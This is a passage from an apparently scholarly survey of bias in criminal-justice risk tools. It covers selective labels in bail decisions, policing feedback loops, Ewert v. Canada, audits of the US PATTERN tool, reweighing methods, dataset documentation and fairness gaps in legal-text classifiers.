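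Mayson separates two explanations for unequal arrest rates because they call for different responses. In 2017, American police arrested black people for murder and robbery at about seven times the rate of white people. If policing distorts such figures, the developer should predict some other event that the records capture more fairly. Where no such event exists, she argues, the state has no basis for using the prediction to restrict anyone's freedom. If the groups do offend at different rates, adjusting the data cannot remove the difference, and she would shift the response to a high score away from detention and towards support, such as treatment or help with employment. She takes no position on which explanation fits violent crime.

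Mayson also opposes adjusting a model until its results are equal across racial groups. Without knowing the true offending rates, a developer who does this replaces one unverified estimate of offending with another. This is a real difficulty, but it also weakens the case for leaving the model alone, because the unadjusted model is the wrong one in the worked example.

Her title is less reliable as a general rule. Bias in the label tends to carry over into the predictions, but bias in who receives a label at all can have the opposite effect.

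### Selective labels in bail decisions

A missed hearing is a selective label, because only defendants whom a judge released can have one.

Suppose judges notice whether a defendant's family comes to court, but the case file doesn't record it. In each of two groups, half the defendants have family present and a 10% chance of missing a later hearing, while the other half have a 30% chance, so the average risk is 20% in both groups. Judges release everyone in Group A, but only those with family present in Group B. Among released defendants, the records then show that 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B missed a hearing, and a model trained on these records rates Group B as half as risky as Group A. The model is more lenient towards Group B because the judges were harsher towards it. If the developer had trained the model to predict the judges' decisions instead, it would have reproduced their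 harshness.

The missing outcomes can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose judges released 60 of 100 defendants with identical files, and 15 of those 60 missed a hearing. If the judges had released all 100, the total could have been anywhere from 15, if none of the other 40 had missed one, to 55, if all of them had. A developer who assumes that the detained are like the released will estimate 25. But judges may have detained those 40 for good reasons that nobody wrote down. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests of a model's accuracy.

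Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a way to compare a model with judges without guessing what detained people would have done. They called it contraction, and it relies on some judges being more lenient than others. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 110 miss a hearing.
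2. The model ranks the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and the researchers remove the 200 it rates as riskiest. This leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released.
3. The researchers count how many of those 700 missed a hearing. If the answer is 90, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

This comparison uses only outcomes that actually happened, so the method works even when judges rely on facts missing from the file, as long as the two judges receive comparable cases. However, it cannot show what would happen if the model released any of the 100 people whom the most lenient judge detained.

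### Comparing models with judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In its simulation, a model that detained as many people as the judges did could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or it could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

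*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the New York judge's task as predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The court records missed hearings, so failure to appear, as a label, depends less on police patrols than a new arrest does.

A model could improve on judges' predictions because judges make systematic errors. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about risk given a defendant's characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. If judges keep overestimating the risk of one kind of defendant, a court using a model can release more of those defendants and detain others who are more likely to miss a hearing. When the errors mostly affect black defendants, correcting them also narrows the racial gap.

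*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) measures how differently New York's judges treated equally risky defendants of different races. Comparing release rates alone is not enough, because average risk may differ by race and misconduct can be observed only for defendants who are released (the selective labels problem). The paper uses the near-random assignment of judges to estimate average risk for each race. It tracks how misconduct among released defendants changes from stricter judges to more lenient ones, then extends that trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. For example, if misconduct were 14% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 16% at 80% and 18% at 90%, a straight line would give 20% at 100%.

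About two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants came from unequal treatment of equally risky defendants, and the rest came from differences in risk. The economists' question-and-answer summary, *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, adds that 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky black defendants. The unequal treatment came partly from racial bias and partly from statistical discrimination, in which a judge treats race as a clue to risk.

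These estimates still depend on recorded misconduct. If police arrest released black defendants more often for the same behaviour, the study overstates their risk, and unequal treatment explains more than two thirds of the gap.

The New York results make a good case that a model can be fairer than the judges it would advise, but it can still be unfair. A sophisticated model tested on New York's bail data discriminated against black defendants even though its training data did not include race. The gains in Kleinberg and colleagues' study also come from a simulation in which the model makes the decisions, whereas in a real court a judge would see the model's recommendation and might follow it for some defendants but not others.

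### Feedback loops in policing

Lum and Isaac (2016) showed in *To Predict and Serve?* how a feedback loop could arise with drug crime. They ran a predictive policing algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was similar in both groups, according to survey-based estimates.

More data does not necessarily correct such an error. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but the police database starts with 60 crimes in the eastern district and 40 in the western one. Each day software sends a patrol to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of the records, and the patrol records one crime there. After one day the expected totals are 60.6 and 40.4, so the eastern share is still 60%, and on average it stays there however long the process runs.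 If the software always chose the district with more records, the totals after 100 days would be 160 and 40, and the eastern share would be 80%.

Ensign and colleagues (2018) analysed this type of process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* and proposed a remedy. The software discards some of the crimes that patrols discover, with a larger share discarded from the district they visit more often. In the example, it would keep 40% of the crimes found in the east and 60% of those found in the west. The expected daily additions are then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the east and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the west, which matches the equal crime in the two districts. A developer needs to know where the patrols went to apply the remedy, and arrest files usually lack that information.

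### Feedback loops through the courts

Courts can also create feedback loops, which is one reason the AI Act requires providers to address such loops in systems that keep learning after release. The simplest loop comes from missing outcomes. If a high score leads a judge to detain someone, the court never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, so the next model has less outcome data on similar people. Without that data to correct it, an overestimate of their risk can last for years.

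Detention may also change what people do later. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) compared similar defendants in Harris County, Texas, and found that those held before trial pleaded guilty more often and later faced more new charges. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) studied Philadelphia and Miami, and also found that detention led to more guilty pleas. Detention reduced later employment too, but the study detected no net effect on future crime, because more offending afterwards offset the offences prevented while people were in jail.

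The effect of detention on reoffending is uncertain, but its effect on the criminal record is clearer. If a judge detains someone because of a mistaken score, that person may plead guilty to get out of jail. The conviction then raises their score in the next case, even if their behaviour never changed.

Supervision can raise or lower recorded reoffending. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledged that probation officers know people's scores on the PCRA, a risk assessment tool, and have discretion over how closely to watch them and what to report. Closer supervision of high scorers can uncover more offences, which makes the tool look accurate, but high scorers also receive more services. If drug treatment works, fewer of them reoffend, and a model trained on the results may underestimate how much drug problems increase the risk of reoffending.

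### Attempts to correct the labels

One response is to require stronger proof before counting someone as a reoffender. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, published in 2025, describes models trained on convictions in a national database. A conviction requires far more evidence than an arrest, so this excludes many people arrested by mistake or on weak suspicion. The article acknowledges that the data still miss crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction.

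That is a large concession. In the worked example, suppose courts convict 60% of the people arrested in each group. Group A then has 90 convictions and Group B has 60, so Group A still looks 1.5 times as risky. Using convictions corrects for false arrests but not for unequal detection. It can also add a distortion when detention leads one group to plead guilty more often.

A standard correction for selective labels gives extra weight to people who were unlikely to get a label. If judges release one in four defendants of a certain type, each released defendant of that type counts as four. The method fails when judges release almost nobody of that type. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is to be expected, because the judges are trying to predict the same outcome that is missing from the data.

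Another way to fill in the missing outcomes, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, is to assume that a type of case would have ended badly if several decision-makers consistently reject it. This makes sense if the judges agree because they all recognise a real danger, but if they share a prejudice, the method records that prejudice as an outcome. The 2023 paper instead treats the assignment of cases to different decision-makers as a natural experiment, an approach similar to that of the bail studies.

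*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) later examined what such data can show about the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could reach. It derives exact answers if, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to the outcome and everyone had a real chance of release. If judges act on information missing from the file, the data generally give only a range.

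A provider can partly check the second condition by looking for types of defendant whom judges never release. Checking the first would require data on what detained people would have done if released, which do not exist. Near-random assignment of judges can help, but the provider needs to know which judge handled each case and how the court assigned it.

Arrest and conviction records also don't reliably show unequal detection. A provider can see that arrest rates differ between two cities, but needs outside evidence to tell whether offending does too. Victim surveys help with crimes such as robbery, where the victim sees the offender, but they cannot be matched to individual defendants. Surveys that ask people about their own offences can capture crimes the police missed. Fogliato and colleagues caution that most of these self-report surveys cover young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia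 and Maricopa County, Arizona, so the results may not apply to a 40-year-old defendant somewhere else.

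## 2018–2026: methods for examining and documenting a dataset before release

In 2018 two official bodies demanded evidence that risk tools work for the people they score. In June the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the federal prison service had broken the law by relying on such tools without ever checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In December the US Congress ordered yearly public reviews of a new tool for federal prisons. Also that year, researchers proposed a standard form for describing datasets. Later cases and reviews show fairly clearly which defects a provider can catch before release and which it is likely to miss.

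### Ewert v. Canada and the duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Prison officials had considered Ewert's results when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

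The Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) largely concerned who had to prove what. Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. An appeal court had rejected Ewert's claim because he had not shown that the prison service's assessment tools gave false results for Indigenous people, or were likely to. Ewert could hardly have shown this, because nobody had completed the necessary analyses. Without them, his expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought some cultural bias more likely than not but could not say whether it was slight or severe.

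Seven of the nine judges held that Ewert had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, without proving the tools inaccurate. The evidence of that failure was strong. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five.

The court allowed the service to keep using the tools only if it studied whether, and by how much, their accuracy differed for Indigenous prisoners. Any further steps would depend on the results. Ewert's constitutional claims failed because of the same lack of evidence, since he could not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate records of test scores, not proof that the tests worked.

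Later research supports the court's view that each tool needs its own check. *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, by Lee, Hanson and Blais, compared 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white people with a history of sexual crimes. The Static-99R, a revision of one of the tools Ewert challenged, predicted new sexual offences about equally well in both groups. The Static-2002R predicted them only for white people, even though it shares eight of its 14 items with the Static-99R. Hanson helped to create both scales, so bias against them is unlikely to explain the unfavourable result.

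The choice of outcome matters too. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* reports "excellent predictive validity" for both groups, measured against returns to federal custody. Some of those returns result from decisions to revoke parole, and the Supreme Court had noted that Indigenous offenders have their parole revoked more often. The index may therefore partly predict what the authorities will do.

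### PATTERN and its public reviews

The American tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), affects how soon people leave federal prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more. PATTERN adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and disciplinary reports. It has separate scales for men and women, and for two outcomes within three years of release: a violent arrest, and "general recidivism", which means any return to federal custody or any new arrest except for most traffic offences.

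The First Step Act, the 2018 law that created PATTERN, requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year, including checking it for disparities between demographic groups. Outside consultants carry out the reviews for the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. They publish the scoring tables, the counts by race and the mistakes they find, so the reviews provide real examples for most steps of an audit.

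### Provenance and the population to be scored

An audit starts with provenance, the history of each item in the dataset. The provider finds out which agency recorded the item, when, for what purpose and under which rules, and who has altered it since. To check this history, the provider can pick 50 finished records at random and trace each back to the original court or police file.

The provider then accounts for everyone excluded from the dataset. PATTERN's developers had records on 280,588 people released between the fiscal years 2009 and 2015, but used only 222,970, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Most of those excluded had entered prison before September 2006 and lacked an assessment on the current form. These people had served longer than others released at the same time. The developers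 had also kept 1,618 people known to have died, although their published account said otherwise. People who die soon after release cannot be arrested, so the data would wrongly count many of them as successes.

The provider next compares the age, sex, ethnicity, offence and region of the people in the sample with those of the people the tool will score, using a recent year's cases. The two groups need not match exactly. *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* explains that the method assumes they do not differ in ways relevant to risk. If women make up 4% of the sample and 12% of a court's cases, an overall accuracy figure depends almost entirely on men. Giving each woman's record more weight would correct the proportions, but the model would still have learned from only a few women.

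### Labels, missing values and changed definitions

The provider checks the labels by comparing a random sample with a second source, such as the court register, and counting the errors by group. Suppose it checks 200 records from each of two groups and finds 12 wrong labels in Group A (6%) and 30 in Group B (15%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. The provider should also count missed arrests separately from arrests attributed to the wrong person, since the first lower a group's apparent risk and the second raise it.

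This check finds clerical errors, but it finds unequal policing only if the second source does not depend on the police. Convictions do not meet that condition, because they follow from the same arrests. In 2023 the US prison service announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to record reconvictions. The National Institute of Justice hoped that a tool trained on reconvictions might show smaller racial differences. A year later it could not say when the data would be ready.

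Developers need to count missing values by group and explain them. Suppose employment is blank for 5% of Group A and 25% of Group B, because interviewers often had no interpreter. If the developer fills each blank with the most common answer, "unemployed", the lack of an interpreter raises people's risk scores. Deleting the incomplete records would remove a quarter of Group B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording why the developer chose its method of filling gaps, why deletion was unsuitable and what the filled cells now mean.

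Definitions can also change between training and use, and this caused PATTERN's worst known errors. The developers trained the model on each person's age at release, but prison staff scored age at the time of assessment, and 11 other items had the same mismatch in dates. An item meant to count completed programmes instead counted programmes that people had joined. Another counted each day of work in the prison industries as a completed work programme.

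When the consultants corrected the variables and retrained the model, 37 of the 60 item weights changed. About 11% of men and 10% of women in custody moved to a different risk level, and 5,130 men moved between low and medium risk. Yet the flawed version had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, which is high for this kind of tool. The errors did not show up in these figures because the developers had calculated them from data with the same faulty definitions.

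Using the tool can introduce further errors. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a check in which the risk level that staff had worked out by hand differed from the computed one for more than 20% of prisoners.

### Testing for proxies

A provider can test for proxy variables by training a second model on the tool's inputs to predict group membership, such as ethnicity, instead of rearrest. An AUC near 0.5 means that this model predicts ethnicity little better than chance, while a value near 1 means that the inputs identify a person's ethnicity almost as well as an ethnicity column would.

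Take 1,000 people, 300 of whom belong to a minority. Of these, 240 live in the eastern district, compared with 140 of the other 700. A random minority member therefore has an 80% chance of living in the east, and a random person from the majority has a 20% chance. If the model guesses minority membership from the district alone, the AUC is the chance that it ranks such a pair correctly, with ties counting half:

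0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The developer repeats the test with all inputs together, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one, and then removes inputs one at a time to see which matter most.

An input with a high result may also carry real information about risk, so the result alone does not prove that the input should be removed. The developer can retrain the tool without it and compare. If, for example, removing the district lowers the AUC for rearrest from 0.72 to 0.71 and narrows the gap in false positive rates from 15 percentage points to 9, the case for removal is strong. If the AUC fell to 0.62, the choice would be much harder. The test also requires data on ethnicity, which EU law allows a provider to use only under strict conditions.

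Deciding whether to keep an input can be hard, as with criminal history in PATTERN. This item adds between 0 and 40 points to a man's general score, and 40 points are enough for a medium rating. Among men released in fiscal year 2019, 33% of white men but only 12% of Black men received 0 points for it. But criminal history is also among the best predictors of a new arrest. The Justice Department kept it and removed two other inputs thought to widen racial disparities, including whether a person had surrendered to prison voluntarily.

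### Errors and calibration by group

With the model trained, the provider calculates its errors separately for each group, using records that played no part in training. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) did this for 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. For men on the general scale, counting a medium or high rating as a prediction of reoffending, the results were:

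| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Among men who stayed out of trouble, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have had a medium or high rating. The COMPAS dispute showed that some imbalance is unavoidable when base rates differ, but the base rates explain only a small part of this imbalance. If the positive predictive value and the false negative rate for Black men had matched those for white men, Chouldechova's formula would give a false positive rate for Black men of about 25%, not 41%. A high PATTERN rating is also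 less reliable for Black men than for white men, so PATTERN's defenders cannot use Northpointe's defense of COMPAS, that a high rating is at least as reliable for Black defendants.

The consultants also tested calibration between groups by comparing people with the same score. They fitted a regression that predicts general recidivism from the PATTERN score, then added race. At a given score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to be arrested or returned to custody, and Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, so the tool overestimated their risk relative to white men. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely than white men to be arrested or returned to custody, so the tool underestimated their risk.

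The difference was reversed on PATTERN's violence scale, where Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence. Describing PATTERN as a whole as biased against Black men, or as biased in their favour, would therefore be wrong for one of its two scales.

These comparisons all rely on recorded arrests, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people for minor offences, the general scale overestimates Black men's relative risk by more than 6.6 points.

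The provider should then combine characteristics, such as race and sex. In the 2019 group, the general recidivism rate was higher for Black men (50%) than for white men (43%), but lower for Black women (27%) than for white women (34%). A table by race alone would not have shown this reversal. PATTERN's general scale for women overestimated Black women's risk relative to white women's by 7.9 points, a larger gap than among men.

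One response to such results is to move the cut-offs between risk levels. In April 2022 the Justice Department did this on the general scales, and estimated that 36% more Black men would qualify as minimum or low risk (Connecticut Public, 2022). It left the violence scales unchanged for public safety reasons. Moving the cut-offs changes who gets the extra credit, but people of different races with the same score still differ in their actual risk. In 2024 the National Institute of Justice called this difference its leading concern about the tool.

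### A later period and another place

Testing a tool on people released later than those it was trained on is stricter than testing it on a random share of the same records. PATTERN's developers trained the tool on people released from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on people released in 2014 and 2015.

Even that was too short. In the 2014–2015 group, the consultants found no significant difference between Black and white men with the same general score. But the tool overestimated Black men's risk by 2 points for releases in 2016, 3 points in 2017 and more than 6 points in 2019. The AUC for men on the general scale was still 0.78 in 2019, so a provider checking only overall accuracy would have noticed little wrong. The consultants suggest that changes in arrest rates may have contributed, but these do not fully explain the results for Black women, whose risk the tool already overestimated in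 the data used to develop it.

Later groups of released people will be harder to interpret. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so some people released afterward had earned extra credit because of their scores. The pandemic also changed early releases and policing.

To test how a tool would work in a new place, the developer can leave out one city at a time, train on the others and test on the omitted city. The AUC may stay high while calibration fails. For example, people scored at 30% may have a rearrest rate of only 15% in the omitted city. Recalibrating the tool to local arrests is right if people there reoffend half as often. But if they reoffend just as often and the police catch half as many of them, the lower scores would reflect missed offences rather than lower risk.

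### How small groups defeat the tests

Every rate in an audit is an estimate, and for small groups it can be a poor one. Suppose a test set contains 200 people from a minority who did not reoffend, and the tool wrongly classed 60 of them as high risk. The false positive rate is 30%, and the usual 95% interval is:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.30 ± 0.064

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 36%. Comparing two groups of this size is even harder, because both estimates are uncertain. If the true rates were 30% and 38%, a standard significance test would fail to detect the difference about six times in ten. A provider who then reported "no significant difference" would be describing the test result accurately, but a court could easily take that phrase to mean that the tool treats both groups alike.

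Narrowing the interval around the false positive rate to ±2 points would require about 2,000 people who did not reoffend. Few developers have records on that many people from a small minority. In the three-input predictor described earlier, about 100 of the 2,000 test records would come from a minority making up 5% of the population. If 70 of those 100 people did not reoffend, the interval around a false positive rate of 30% would be about ±11 points.

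Dividing even a large dataset by several characteristics at once soon leaves some groups very small. The review of PATTERN included 5,157 women, but only 96 were Asian, and only one of those was arrested for violence. The tool had not rated her medium or high risk, so its false negative rate for this group was 100%. The review marks such results as uncertain if any count used to calculate them is below 30.

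Pooling several years of data helps by enlarging the sample, as long as the definitions stayed the same. Merging groups also enlarges the sample, but it can hide differences between them. For example, an "other" category that combined Asian and Native American men would average base rates of 28% and 72%. Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 40 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about two will look significant by chance even if the tool treats everyone alike.

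The most honest course is for the provider to decide before testing how large a gap between groups would matter, and then to publish the estimated gap with its confidence interval. If the interval includes both no gap and an unacceptable one, the provider has not shown that the tool is safe for that group. The court took a similar position in Ewert, where it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to do more research rather than to assume that the tools worked.

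### Resampling, relabelling and reweighing

When an audit finds an imbalance, the developer can change the training data before fitting the model. Suppose 1,000 records contain two groups, and a positive label means a new arrest:

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 360 | 600 | 40% |
| Group B | 100 | 300 | 400 | 25% |
| Both | 340 | 660 | 1,000 | 34% |

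Reweighing keeps every record and every label but makes some records count for more in training. The weight for each combination of group and label is the number of records there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Group A makes up 60% of the data and 34% of all labels are positive, so without any link there would be 0.60 × 0.34 × 1,000 = 204 positive records in Group A. There are in fact 240, which gives a weight of 204/240 = 0.85. The four weights are:

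| | Expected records | Actual records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, new arrest | 204 | 240 | 0.85 |
| Group A, no new arrest | 396 | 360 | 1.10 |
| Group B, new arrest | 136 | 100 | 1.36 |
| Group B, no new arrest | 264 | 300 | 0.88 |

During training, the program multiplies the penalty for a mistake on each record by that record's weight. For people with a new arrest, the weight is 1.36 in Group B and 0.85 in Group A. After weighting, both groups have an arrest rate of 34%, so group membership by itself no longer predicts the label.

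Resampling has much the same effect. The developer draws a new training set in which positive records from Group B appear more often and those from Group A less often. The repeated records don't add new people to the data, and a flexible model may memorise them.

Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes. The developer trains a rough model to find borderline cases, then changes the 36 positive records in Group A with the lowest predicted risk to negative and the 36 negative records in Group B with the highest predicted risk to positive. Both groups now have a positive rate of 34%, but 72 people have an outcome that contradicts their file. That would be hard to defend in court unless the developer had good evidence that the original labels were wrong.

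All three methods suit a case where the groups reoffend equally often and the recorded gap comes from policing. Even then, they make the recorded rates equal but do not correct them to the true rate. In the earlier example of label bias, 30% of each group reoffended, but the police recorded only 15% and 10%. Reweighing would bring both groups to 12.5%, which removes the false difference but is still less than half the true rate. It also cannot identify the offenders the police missed.

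If the labels are accurate, reweighing introduces an error. A model given only group membership would now score everyone at 34%, although 40% of Group A and 25% of Group B reoffend. It would overestimate the risk in Group B by 9 points and underestimate it in Group A by 6. People in Group B might stay in jail as a result. The testing data should keep their original weights, because the scores would seem perfectly calibrated on reweighted data.

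Reweighing does not guarantee equal results across groups. It removes the overall link between group and label, but not that between group and inputs. If members of Group A have more prior arrests and the model relies on them, the group's average score may remain higher.

This may help explain why official bodies have been slow to adopt such methods. The National Institute of Justice said in December 2021 that its consultants would test new techniques for removing bias from PATTERN. In its August 2024 review, the institute reported that they were still looking for a solution.

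### ISO/IEC guidance on bias and data quality

In 2021, ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, issued the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027. It describes where bias in AI systems comes from and how to measure it at each stage of a system's life. Any developer can use it, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, describes ways to reduce unwanted bias from the planning stage through to use. It covers systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number, which include risk assessment tools.

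The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning more generally. Part 1 defines concepts and terms. Part 2 provides quality measures, such as completeness and accuracy, and Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality. Part 4 describes the process step by step, including labelling, and Part 5 covers oversight by an organisation's leadership. A provider could use the series to organise most of the audit described above, but would still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. European bodies are drafting separate standards for the AI Act.

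### Datasheets, model cards and data cards

An audit is of little use to a court if nobody writes it down. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. They proposed that every dataset should have one too, and grouped their questions under seven headings. For a risk tool, the answers would include:

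- Motivation: who created the dataset, who paid for it and for what purpose. Police may have kept the records to manage their own work, not to predict behaviour.
- Composition: what each record represents, whether the records are a sample of a larger set, what is missing and which subgroups the data identify. Here the provider would state that only released defendants have an outcome.
- Collection: how and when the agencies gathered the data, and whether the people concerned knew or consented.
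- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: how the developer filled gaps and defined rearrest, and whether the raw data still exist.
- Uses: what others have done with the dataset and what nobody should use it for.
- Distribution: who may obtain it and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors and tells users about them.

The datasheet questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices. They advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan can still be changed. They also warned that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains or prove that it measures what it should. PATTERN's developers, for example, wrote in published descriptions that one item counted completed programmes, and only a check of the code and data showed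 otherwise.

Model cards describe the trained model. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) summarises their contents as who made the model and when, its intended use and limitations, and how well it performs. A good card for a risk tool would give error rates for each group, with confidence intervals. Data cards, proposed in 2022, contain similar information to datasheets but are written for the teams that work with a dataset.

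Most of the evidence on how well people fill in these forms comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that in July 2022 only 40% of the site's models and 28% of its datasets had a non-empty card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found a similar share, 31%, among 24,065 datasets in March 2023.

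Popular datasets had much more complete cards. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Most of the rest described the dataset's contents and structure.

Model cards are also often incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards and found that most of the widely downloaded models had one, though some cards were far more informative than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Several other categories appeared in fewer than half of the cards, and over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand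 the model's outputs.

Developers write these cards voluntarily, and few of the cards concern courts, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a company would write for a probation service. Still, the figures are some evidence that a blank template is not enough, because developers tend to describe what they built in more detail than whom it might harm.

Someone other than a dataset's creators can write its datasheet later, but with less information. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes datasheets for the COMPAS data, which ProPublica had published six years earlier, and for two other popular datasets. It uses a shorter format for the rest because writing a full datasheet for each one would have been too demanding.

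## 2019–2026: language models trained on judgments and other legal text

Court tools that suggest applicable law or draft rulings are trained mainly on prose, which is harder to audit than a table of arrests and hearings because it has no columns for details such as the judge's assumptions or how the defendant spoke. In 2019 Rice and colleagues published one of the early studies of bias in word representations that software had learned from legal texts. By 2025 researchers were asking chatbots to sentence the same defendant twice, with one personal detail changed.

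### How bias enters legal text

Published judgments are a small and uneven sample of disputes. Settled cases produce no judgment, and many courts publish only some of their rulings. Suppose two courts each refuse bail in 40 of 100 cases. The first publishes everything. The second publishes its 40 refusals, which need fuller reasons, but only 20 of the 60 rulings that grant bail. A model trained on the published text would learn a refusal rate of 40% for the first court and 67% for the second.

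Using judgments in only one language can narrow the sample further. *IBPS* (2025) describes a system that predicts bail decisions from Indian High Court judgments. Its developers used only judgments in English, although many bail decisions in India are in regional languages.

The wording of a judgment also depends on its outcome. A judge usually writes the summary of the facts after deciding the case, and may leave out details that didn't matter to the decision. Different judges may describe the same hesitant witness as "evasive" or "nervous". A model that learns to predict outcomes from these summaries is partly learning from the judge's evaluation.

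Parties who can pay for a good lawyer and an expert witness put more favourable evidence into the record, and those who can't may settle or never sue. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that judges may see people without a lawyer as less competent.

Old judgments also reflect the court practice of their time. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. A model trained mostly on the earlier rulings would overestimate a mother's chances of sole custody today, even though the written law was gender-neutral throughout.

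Large language models add another source of bias because their makers train them on large collections of web pages before anyone adapts them to legal work. Those pages contain stereotypes that a judge would be unlikely to put in a ruling.

### Classifiers and general-purpose models

A classifier trained on judgments does one job, such as predicting whether an appeal will succeed. Its developer chooses the judgments and the labels, and can in principle examine all of them.

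A general-purpose model can summarise, translate or draft a ruling. Its maker first trains it on a huge body of text, then usually trains it further on people's ratings of its answers. A legal technology company may then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of judgments. Or it may leave the model unchanged and write a prompt containing instructions, the case file and relevant precedents. In both cases, the company sees only the data it adds.

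The two overlap, since even the small classifiers in a 2022 benchmark for fairness in legal text processing started from models that others had trained on general text.

### FairLex and unequal accuracy

That benchmark is the subject of Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*. They assembled four sets of court decisions, trained a classifier on each and tested it on later cases. Their measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. The largest gaps between groups were:

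| Court data | Task | Best-scoring group | Worst-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, about 11,000 cases | Which rights the state violated | Cases against Central and Eastern European states: 70.2 | Cases against other states: 48.7 |
| US Supreme Court, 9,262 cases | Subject area of the case | Organisations as respondents: 81.1 | Individuals as respondents: 74.9 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, over 85,000 cases | Whether the request succeeds | Criminal law: 83.4 | Public law: 56.9 |
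| Chinese criminal courts, about 100,000 cases | Length of sentence, in six bands | Beijing: 66.8 | Sichuan: 56.4 |

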